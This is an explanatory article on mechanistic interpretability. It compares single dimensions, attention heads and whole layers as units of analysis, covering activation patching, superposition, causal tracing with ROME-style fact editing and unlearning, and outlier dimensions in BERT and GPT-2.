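# Choosing the unit of analysis in neural network interpretability: single dimensions, attention heads or whole layers

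## The units a transformer offers and how they are tested

Developers write a neural network's training procedure, but training on data sets the millions or billions of weights that turn an input into an output. This process leaves no record of what any weight is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterwards. They divide the network into parts, propose a role for each part, and test the proposal by interfering with the part and observing the output.

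Researchers must first decide how to divide a transformer into parts, and there are always several ways to do it. A part can be as large as a whole layer or as small as one number inside a vector, and researchers call this size the granularity of the analysis. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) organise their survey of the field by the type of component studied, because that type determines what kinds of findings are possible. They also complain that authors often leave their units undefined.

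### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, then updates these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, which works on each position separately.

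*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in terms that much later work has adopted. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every attention component and every MLP reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier components have added. An embedding dimension is one coordinate of this vector.

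An attention layer consists of several attention heads running in parallel. Each head computes a value vector v_j = W_V x_j from the residual stream x_j at every position j it can attend to. It mixes those vectors into r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where the attention weight A_ij sets how much position i takes from position j, and then adds W_O r_i to the stream at position i. Programmers usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. Elhage and colleagues show that this product equals a sum with one term per head, so a researcher can remove or replace one head's term without changing the others.

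An MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to map the result back to the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the MLP neurons. There are typically four times as many neurons as embedding dimensions.

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient specimen because it is small enough to search. It offers the following units:

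| Unit | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Whole layers | 12 full outputs, plus 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs |
| Attention heads | 144 (12 in each layer) |
| Embedding dimensions | 768, the same ones at every layer |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 (12 × 4 × 768) |
| Non-empty subsets of the heads | 2^144 − 1, about 2 × 10^43 |
| Directions in the residual stream | infinitely many |

A computer can test each entry in the first four rows in turn, but the fifth row has too many. Any n units form 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets, and for the 768 embedding dimensions that number has 232 digits. Groups still matter because a network may well spread one function over several units. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, point out that finding such a group by removing every possible combination is an NP-hard problem, for which nobody knows an efficient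 exact method, and that the usual shortcuts can miss the right group. The directions in the last row can't be listed at all, because a direction is a weighted combination of dimensions and the weights can take any value. A researcher has to find a direction by optimisation, which means training something that was not part of the original network.

Sajjad and colleagues use "neuron" for any single output dimension of any component, and Mueller and colleagues use it in much the same way in their survey. The term then covers both embedding dimensions and MLP neurons, although the case for reading meaning into a single embedding dimension is much weaker than for a single MLP neuron.

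### Ablation, patching and the indirect effect

The oldest test is ablation, which overwrites a unit's activation (the value it takes on a given input) to see what the model can no longer do. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Zero isn't a neutral choice, because a unit's ordinary value may be far from zero, and the rest of the network then receives a value that never occurs in normal operation. Mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over some set of texts, and resampling ablation uses its activation on a randomly chosen input.

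All three variants remove everything the unit carries, whether or not it is relevant to the behavior being studied. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may lower the probability of "is" relative to "are" after a sentence about a dog. A researcher looking for neurons that handle subject-verb agreement would then include this one, even though it has no general role in grammar.

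Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on a second prompt that differs in one respect, "The Louvre is in", and saves the internal activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with one unit set to the value it had on the Louvre prompt, and repeats this for every unit of interest. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the unit carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are English statements about a location, so units that track only those facts hardly change between them and don't show up in the results. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead pick out units that track language.

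Patching can go in either direction between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of it. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical component C that needs input from both A and B. Restoring either one alone has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so the first test misses both. The second test finds them because corrupting either one disrupts C. If C needs only one of the two inputs, the first test finds both A and B, but the second misses them because C can still use whichever one is intact. A search in one direction can therefore miss part of a mechanism, whatever the size of the unit.

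Causal mediation analysis puts a number on these effects. The framework comes from the study of causes in fields such as medicine, where a drug may act on a disease directly and also give patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which in turn affects the disease. The aspirin is a mediator. In a network the mediator V is the chosen unit. Let m be a measure of the output, v the value V takes on the input x, and v′ the value that the researcher puts in its place. Mueller and colleagues write the indirect effect as

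IE = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x),

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes. For the input "The key", m could be the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are", and v′ the unit's value on "The keys". A large indirect effect means that the unit passes on much of the difference between singular and plural.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the framework to language models in a study of gender bias. In its worked example, the model follows "The nurse said that" with "he" at a probability of 3.1% and "she" at 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio, here roughly a 93-fold increase. A unit's indirect effect is the proportional change when the prompt keeps "nurse" and only that unit is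 set to the value it would have had with "man".

Vig and colleagues intervened on the attention weights of GPT-2 small head by head, using a related task in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Intervening on ten heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144, and the first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. This seems to support treating the head as a unit, though a little less strongly than the small number of heads suggests, because many of the remaining heads had the opposite effect and partly cancelled the others in the total that the ten matched.

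Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if ablating a set of units changes the behaviour, this supports a claim about that intervention on the prompts tested, but doesn't show that those units are the only ones responsible. Several explanations can fit the same result from any of these tests, and there are more possible explanations when the units are finer.

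### When the unit is a whole layer

A researcher learns nothing from the largest patch, which replaces a layer's full output at every token position with its values on another prompt. Suppose the patched layer is layer 6 in a 12-layer model. Layers 7 to 12 get all their information about the input from that output. Write the model as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is everything up to and including layer 6 and g is everything after it. The patched run computes g(h(x′)) = f(x′), which is the same output the model gives when run on the other prompt, x′.

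The same holds for layer 2 and layer 11. Every layer's indirect effect equals the total effect of changing the prompt, so the test cannot distinguish between layers or show how any one of them works. Mueller and colleagues call the full layer a causal bottleneck and say this is why mechanistic work rarely uses it as a unit.

Two narrower patches avoid the problem. A researcher can patch the residual stream at only one token position, such as the word "Colosseum". If the patch changes the answer at layer 3 but not at layer 10, the relevant information has moved to other positions by layer 10. The researcher can instead patch only what a layer's attention or MLP adds to the stream, which leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. Results reported for "a layer" usually come from one of these two patches, which measure quite different things.

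### Rotating the residual stream

The single embedding dimension is at the other end of the scale, and the objection to using it as a unit comes from the architecture. For any rotation R of the 768-dimensional space, we can replace every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with RW, and every matrix W that reads from it with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The stream then holds Rh where it used to hold the vector h, and each reading matrix computes WRᵀRh = Wh, as before. Every head and every MLP therefore receives the same values, and the model's output is unchanged for every input.

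Yet each coordinate of the stream now has different content. If dimension 300 used to rise with plural nouns, it is now a mixture of all 768 old dimensions and probably tracks nothing in particular. Dimension 300 can therefore do different things in two models that behave identically, so the architecture gives no reason to expect it to have a particular meaning. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues say the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning no special set of coordinates.

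Statements about larger units still hold after the rotation. Patching the whole vector at some position has the same effect before and after, and so does ablating a head. Statements about a direction u also hold if u is rotated with the stream, because the dot product of Ru and Rh equals that of u and h. But the rotation undermines the claim that an axis deserves attention merely for being an axis. The same is true of the coordinates inside a head (64 of them in GPT-2 small), since these affect the stream only through the product W_O W_V, and a rotation inserted between those two matrices cancels out.

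Normalisation slightly weakens the argument. Transformers rescale the stream before each part uses it, and the common method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average over all coordinates and then scales each coordinate separately. Both steps depend on the choice of axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a model with a version of normalisation that lacks this dependence, found that it performed as well as the original, and then rotated it. The loss, initially about 3 nats, rose slightly, by less than the difference between two training runs with different random starting points. They also trained models with random rotations between the layers, and those learned equally well.

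The argument concerns what the architecture permits, but training may still favour some axes. Real models have a few outlier dimensions with abnormally large values, which the same paper tentatively attributes to the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights.

MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the inputs (1, −1) to two neurons into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the next matrix can't compensate for a rotation of the neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the nonlinearity "breaks the symmetry" and gives the neurons a privileged basis. A concept that lines up with one neuron can switch on and off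 without disturbing the others, which encourages training to align concepts with neurons but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### More concepts than dimensions

MLP neurons in language models often don't correspond to single concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

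Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with three colours in a plane. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), so they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. A mixture of r red, g green and b blue has first coordinate r − (g + b)/2. This coordinate rises with red and falls with green and blue, so anyone who studied it alone would find a polysemantic unit, even though each colour has a well-defined direction.

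Packing three concepts into two dimensions can place different colours at the same point. Dark red, with amounts (1/3, 0, 0), and a medium salmon, with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), both land on (1/3, 0), because the salmon's green and blue cancel most of its red. No later layer could tell the two colours apart. The collision disappears if at most two of the three concepts are ever present at once, because each point in the plane then belongs to only one colour. A network can use superposition when its concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

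Reading a concept back out takes a nonlinearity. Suppose only green is present, at strength 1. The dot product of the stored vector with the green direction is 1, and with the red and blue directions it is −1/2. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, which leaves green at strength 1. With red and green both at strength 1, the dot products are 1/2 for red and green and −1 for blue, so ReLU still picks out the right two colours but at half their strength. The literature calls this error interference.

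Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network with two dimensions on five features of unequal importance. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

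A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. There is still a limit on how many concepts can be present together before the readout breaks down. For a model with d dimensions and simple on-or-off concepts, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that well-spread directions allow exact recovery of any set of up to roughly √d present concepts. If the concepts occur at random and an occasional failure is tolerable, the limit rises to the order of d/log n, where n is the number of stored concepts.

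These results come from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much carries over to real networks. If superposition is common in real networks, single dimensions are the wrong units for finding concepts. Sets of dimensions are too, because adding more axes does not align them with the directions that represent concepts. This is the main motive for sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that produce a large dictionary of candidate directions.

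### Choosing among the units

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components. Neurons and attention heads are both polysemantic, and other research suggests that attention weights, though they look easy to read, are often misleading. Edits to single layers suggest that a layer is too coarse a unit, yet some representations seem to extend over several layers.

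The argument is convincing against treating these components as units of meaning, but less so against using them as places to intervene. A head is part of the computation whether or not it has one describable job, so ablating it changes something the model uses. This is not guaranteed for a learned direction, because the training that finds it may produce one that can affect the output but that the model does not use in normal operation. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the current alternatives, including sparse dictionaries, lack solid theoretical foundations.

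Mueller and colleagues treat the choice of unit as a trade-off between four qualities of an explanation. An explanation is sparse if it involves as little of the network as possible, selective if it covers the behaviour in question and little else, general if it holds over a wide range of inputs, and faithful if it accurately reflects what the original model does. Taking the entire network as one unit gives perfect generality but explains nothing. Moving to finer units tends to improve sparsity and selectivity, but it also tends to lengthen the search and, once the search requires training, to reduce faithfulness.

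Which quality to give up depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues recommend directions from an unsupervised method, such as a sparse autoencoder, for explaining a behaviour without a prior theory, since these are the easiest units to interpret. To test a hypothesis, they prefer subspaces of several dimensions. Distributed alignment search can find these by training a subspace so that patching it changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. This requires pairs of inputs that differ in the one relevant variable, and a failure doesn't show what was wrong with the hypothesis. Heads, neurons or whole layers may be good enough for editing a model or just locating a behaviour.

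The evidence for this advice is still limited because few studies compare different units on the same task. In one comparison that the survey cites, ablating sparse-autoencoder directions reduced bias more effectively than ablating neurons. In another, directions derived from labelled examples steered a model's output better than sparse-autoencoder directions did.

As a rule of thumb, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest first patching the residual stream at each layer and position, which takes little compute, and then patching heads, neurons or learned features only where the first patches had an effect. This way, researchers don't have to choose a unit of analysis in advance.

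## Factual recall located by layer

Layers have been most useful as units for studying factual recall, where a language model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced such answers to MLPs in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then changed individual facts by editing one of those MLPs. The models in this early work are small by current standards, but researchers still argue about what the results mean for editing and removing knowledge.

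### Causal tracing

The method, a form of activation patching called causal tracing, runs the model three times on each prompt. The first run is normal, and the researcher saves all the activations. In the second run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), so that the vectors no longer identify the landmark. The third run has the same noise, but the researcher resets the state at one layer and one token position to its saved value and lets the model compute the rest.

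The total effect of the noise is how much the correct answer's probability falls from the first run to the second. The indirect effect of the restored state is how much that probability rises from the second run to the third.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a state in the last layers at the final token recovered much of the lost probability, as expected, since the model reads its prediction from there. The new finding was a second site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring the full state there recovered 8.7 points at layer 15, according to the main text, although a figure in the appendix implies about 6.5.

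The full state at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added at that position, so this result doesn't show which layers produced the effect. The researchers therefore restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers together. At the last subject token, ten MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points and ten attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The most effective MLP window, centred on layer 17, covered layers 13 to 22. So the evidence for middle-layer MLPs applies to a band covering a fifth of the model, not to any single layer in it.

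Another experiment supports the role of the MLPs. The researchers restored a state at the last subject token but kept the later MLP outputs at that token as they were under noise. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring states in higher layers still had most of its effect. Fixing the attention outputs instead caused no such change. A clean early state apparently helps only if the middle MLPs can process it.

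From this, the paper hypothesises that each middle MLP takes in a representation of the subject and adds remembered facts about it to the residual stream. Under this hypothesis, attention in later layers then copies the result to the final token. The paper also conjectures that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. Individual prompts can differ from the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", for example, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name.

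### Editing the MLP of one layer

To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites a fact by changing one matrix, W, in one layer. W maps the activations k of the MLP neurons to the MLP's output Wk. ROME treats W as a memory in which k is a key that identifies the fact's subject and Wk is the value stored under that key.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the neuron activations at the last subject token over a set of short texts that end with "Space Needle". This gives the key k\*. An optimiser then searches for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while barely changing its predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. Finally, ROME replaces W with

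Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C records which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. Multiplying out gives Ŵk\* = v\*, as intended. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is zero if k has no component along the direction C⁻¹k\*. So although ROME selects a layer to edit, the edit acts along a single direction in the space of neuron activations, which is a much finer unit than a layer.

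Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts they built for this purpose. After edits to GPT-2 XL, the false answer was more probable than the true one on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose facts should not change, the true answer was more probable on 75.4% of prompts, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did worse, with 87.9% on paraphrases and 40.4% on similar subjects.

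Edits made around layer 18 carried over best to paraphrases, close to where tracing had found the largest MLP effect. Meng and colleagues took this match as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. Tracing results also guided the choice of layers for MEMIT, a successor that spreads its edits over several layers and can change many facts at once.

### Tracing as a guide to editing

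That confirmation compared averages, but if tracing shows where a model stores each fact, it should also predict the best layer to edit for each one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They traced each fact with windows of five MLP layers, then used ROME to edit it separately at each of nine layers. They measured success mainly by the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

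Causal tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but ROME and MEMIT successfully edit facts in layers 4–9. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression over all the edits, layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

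These percentages overstate how much the choice of layer matters. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so layer choice probably explains the variation in scores mostly because of failures at that last layer. Such high scores also leave little variation for tracing to predict.

Further experiments by Hase and colleagues are therefore more informative. They added four other editing goals, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the true answer to a prompt with a noised subject. They edited with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added most when they fine-tuned the model to answer a noised prompt, the task most like causal tracing. Knowing where tracing had located a fact was of almost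 no use, even for erasing it.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others have added to the residual stream. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable. Meng and colleagues cite a finding that the order of layers can change with little effect, but Hase and colleagues cite work in which swapping layers badly damaged a model.

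A successful edit is not evidence of where the model stored a fact if edits can also work in other layers. ROME therefore gives the storage hypothesis much less support than it seemed to, but this doesn't refute the tracing results. Tracing measures which states carry information about the subject during a run, and Hase and colleagues still credit it with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works best on average.

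### One prompt read by layer and by head

A model may store dozens of facts about the Colosseum, and even a correct trace doesn't show how it selects the one the prompt calls for. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied this step mainly in Pythia-2.8b (2.8 billion parameters), using 106 prompts covering ten kinds of fact.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda used direct logit attribution. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum and the map from it to the logits is approximately linear, researchers can calculate how much each head or MLP adds directly to the score of "Italy". They also split each head's contribution by the tokens the head copied information from.

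"Summing Up the Facts" identifies four kinds of contribution at the final token. Subject heads copy facts from the subject's tokens, whether or not the prompt calls for those facts. Relation heads take information from words such as "in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the final token raise the scores of many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one. Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and the MLPs 30%, excluding a few components that lowered it.

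Chughtai and colleagues call this arrangement additive and illustrate it with a model that must recognise multiples of 6. One part adds 1 point if a number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 point if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, although neither part tests for divisibility by 6.

To study how a model completes "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", a researcher using causal tracing would add noise to "The Colosseum" and restore the original outputs of the middle MLPs at its last token. If the prompt follows the average pattern, the probability of "Italy" would partly recover. The researcher would conclude that the middle MLPs look up facts about the Colosseum at that token, before the model processes "in the country of", and that later attention layers carry the answer to the end of the prompt.

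The study of heads places the decisive step at the final word, "of". Pythia's three highest-scoring answers among those checked were Italy, Albania and Rome, in that order. Albania has no connection with the Colosseum and Rome is not a country, so the model clearly did more than retrieve one stored answer. Individual heads account for the pattern:

- Head 2 in layer 17, a subject head, extracts "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman" from the Colosseum's vector. Head 9 in layer 21, which usually supplies sports, extracts "fight".
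- Head 22 in layer 23, a mixed head, adds about 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" from the subject's tokens and 0.30 from the words that ask for a country.
- Head 8 in layer 26 adds 1.07 to "Italy" but 1.21 to "Rome". On its own it would give the wrong answer.

The heads that supply facts about the Colosseum raise the score of "Rome", and the components that favour countries raise the score of "Albania". Both raise the score of "Italy", which is why it ends up highest.

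The general preference for countries strongly affects the model's predictions. On prompts that ask which country a landmark is in, the model's average loss, a measure of its prediction error, was 0.51. In an ablation, removing the direct contribution of the subject heads raised the loss by 250%, while removing that of the relation heads, which have no information about the particular landmark, raised it by 710%.

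Causal tracing could not have found these relation heads. The noise affects only the subject, so heads that respond only to "in the country of" produce nearly the same output in all three runs and have an indirect effect close to zero. Direct logit attribution, in turn, ignores effects that reach the output only through later components, and the early MLPs that add facts to the Colosseum's vector act mostly in this way. The two accounts are compatible, and Chughtai and colleagues start from the tracing result, since the subject heads can copy facts only after those MLPs have added them.

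The head account also has limits. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that their division of heads into types is somewhat arbitrary and that their dataset is small. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, some relation heads did favour the correct answer, because earlier attention had already copied facts about the subject onto the relation words. When the researchers blocked that attention, one of these heads went back to boosting the same set of sports for every athlete.

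### Choosing layers for editing and unlearning

These results suggest that layers are good enough for editing a fact but too coarse for explaining how a model recalls it. Later work supports the claim about editing mainly when the goal is to overwrite an answer.

Some recent editing methods keep the layer as the unit but choose it differently. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) selects layers with gradients instead of tracing scores, which predict editing success poorly. The gradients measure how small changes to a layer's weights would affect the old and new answers. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results for tracing. In its experiments on Gemma 3, a model that handles images as well as text, editing the layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0 on one measure of generalisation, against 70.9 for editing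 the last three. Choosing layers separately for each input scored 76.3 but did slightly worse on another measure of generalisation. The last three layers are a weak baseline, given how badly ROME did in the last layer of GPT-J.

Other methods use smaller units because editing a layer can also change facts that weren't targeted. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editors based on causal tracing often changed similar but unrelated facts, and that selecting individual neurons reduced this damage but made the output somewhat less fluent. *SCAN* (2026) selects components within layers and outperformed the methods it was compared with on almost every measure after 1,000 successive edits. In Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B, the components it selected were concentrated in shallow and middle-to-deep layers rather than in a single middle band.

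Unlearning is a harder test because it aims to remove information from the model, and a new answer can hide the old one without removing it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) hypothesises that it is best to edit the MLPs that look up a fact. If an edit only blocks a later step, the fact still enters the residual stream, and someone may find another way to extract it. On this view, understanding how recall works does help in choosing where to edit.

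The evidence that such targeting helps is mixed. After controlled experiments, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, 2025) rejected the assumption that finding and changing specific parameters is an effective way to remove knowledge. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes what appears to be the same study and reports that changing randomly chosen regions worked equally well.

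Such studies have to estimate where a model stores its knowledge. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) instead chose the location in advance. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups, and let each group's details update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They could then score each unlearning method on whether it changed the right weights, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect result.

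For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple method given the true locations scored 0.915. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME that edits early-to-middle layers, was the least successful at making the model forget. The researchers then trained the models on other people's details to see whether the forgotten addresses would resurface. The fewest resurfaced after the method with the true locations, while a large share resurfaced after AlphaEdit. For numerical details, however, the best existing method withstood this retraining equally well.

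The design puts layer-based methods at a disadvantage because Boglioni and colleagues scattered the weights over nearly all layers, so no choice of layers could have matched those weights. Ordinary training may distribute facts quite differently. Still, the result shows that forgetting can be more durable when a method changes the weights that hold the information, and that a model can stop giving an answer without losing the information. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accordingly treats evidence about location as only one factor in choosing which weights to update, and considers whether that choice should change as unlearning proceeds.

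## Outlier dimensions in embeddings

Real transformers have outlier dimensions, which are embedding dimensions whose values can be many times larger than the rest. Elhage and colleagues found between 20 and 60 of them in a typical layer of a model with 1,280 embedding dimensions. These outliers are surprising because rotating the residual stream leaves a transformer's output unchanged, so no dimension should stand out from the others. A strong feature should lie along some arbitrary direction, with each coordinate holding only a small part of it. Disabling just one outlier dimension can badly damage a model, which makes it tempting to ask what concept that dimension represents.

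### Disabling two dimensions of BERT

The first measurements came from BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. Each BERT layer ends with LayerNorm, which has a learned scaling factor and a learned bias for every dimension. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) counted a dimension as an outlier if both values were at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. They loosened these thresholds slightly for two of their six models. BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, had two outliers, dimensions 308 and 381.

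To disable a dimension, the researchers set its scaling factor and bias to zero in every layer. In BERT-base this changes 24 of about 110 million parameters. They then measured the loss on masked words in Wikipedia text:

| Model | Full model | One random dimension | Most damaging outlier | All outliers | As many random dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 (2 dimensions) | 2.28 |
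| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 4.53 (2) | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.22 | 5.49 (3) | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 1.95 | 3.21 | 6.92 (3) | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.03 | 5.23 | 7.85 (2) | 2.00 |

As controls, the third column averages over all the other dimensions, disabled one at a time, and the last column averages over 1,000 random draws. Large parameters alone don't explain the damage. When the researchers disabled the 24 positions with the largest biases anywhere in BERT-base, the loss rose only to 3.42. Disabling the outliers in the last layer alone did little damage, but the damage grew as they included more layers.

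The two dimensions also seemed to specialise, 308 in meaning and 381 in grammar. In versions of BERT-base fine-tuned for particular tasks, disabling 308 lowered the score by 23.4 points on judging whether two sentences are similar in meaning, but by only 2.2 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Disabling 381 lowered the same scores by 4.4 and 22.2 points. However, when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both dimensions before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points, so the rest of the model could learn to compensate for their loss.

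### Token frequency and task labels

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* that these dimensions reflect how common a token is. In BERT-base, they found that the size of each outlier coordinate correlated with the token's frequency in the training data much more strongly than random coordinates did. For dimension 381, the correlation peaked in the middle layers, where disabling the dimension also did the most harm. For dimension 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but disabling the dimension hurt word prediction most in the late layers, so frequency explains this dimension less well.

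To test for a causal link, Puccetti and colleagues trained three small BERT models from the same starting weights and tested how well each judged whether one sentence follows from another. In the model trained on nearly standard data, disabling the most damaging outlier cut accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%. For the second model, they replaced many occurrences of common tokens with rare ones, and disabling any single dimension then lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points. This supports the frequency hypothesis, although the researchers acknowledge that the altered data also made the model less accurate before any dimension was disabled. The third model's result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Its training data contained the token that separates sentences about a tenth as often, yet disabling its single outlier cut accuracy from 79.2% to 47.4%.

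Outlier dimensions can also encode the answer to a task. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks. For each model, they used only the dimension with the highest variance, x. Their rule assigned one label if x > μ + ε and the other otherwise, where μ was the dimension's average and ε was the offset between −50 and 50 that worked best on the training data.

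For GPT-2, this rule classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91.69% accuracy, against 91.77% for the full model. It did much worse for BERT (77.58% against 91.86%) and RoBERTa (63.85% against 94.35%). In BERT, though, the dimension with the fifth-largest variance was almost as good as the full model at judging whether a sentence answers a question.

The rule doesn't show that GPT-2 has a sentiment dimension. Fine-tuning had just trained the model to separate positive reviews from negative ones, so it had to encode that difference somewhere. The same few dimensions remained outliers across tasks, so after different fine-tuning they could separate different labels. The rule also reads only the dimension's value, so it doesn't show that the full model's own classifier depends on that value.

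### The effect on cosine similarity

Outlier dimensions also distort measurements of whole layers. Researchers often compare two layer outputs using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

One large shared coordinate can make two embeddings look similar by cosine similarity even when they have almost nothing else in common. For example, two 768-dimensional vectors might both have the value 50 in one coordinate, while their other 767 entries are all 1 or −1 and have a dot product near zero. The dot product of the full vectors is then about 50² = 2500, and each has a squared length of 2500 + 767 = 3267, so their cosine similarity is about 2500/3267, or 0.77. Without the shared coordinate, it would be near zero.

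Real models can be more extreme. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) compared 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four models. In layer 11 of XLNet, a model of about BERT's size, the average similarity was 0.981, and one dimension accounted for 99.6% of it. In XLNet's final layer, the top dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Timkey and van Schijndel traced the similarity of random words in late layers to a few dimensions, whereas earlier work had found the same similarity and treated it as a property of the whole space.

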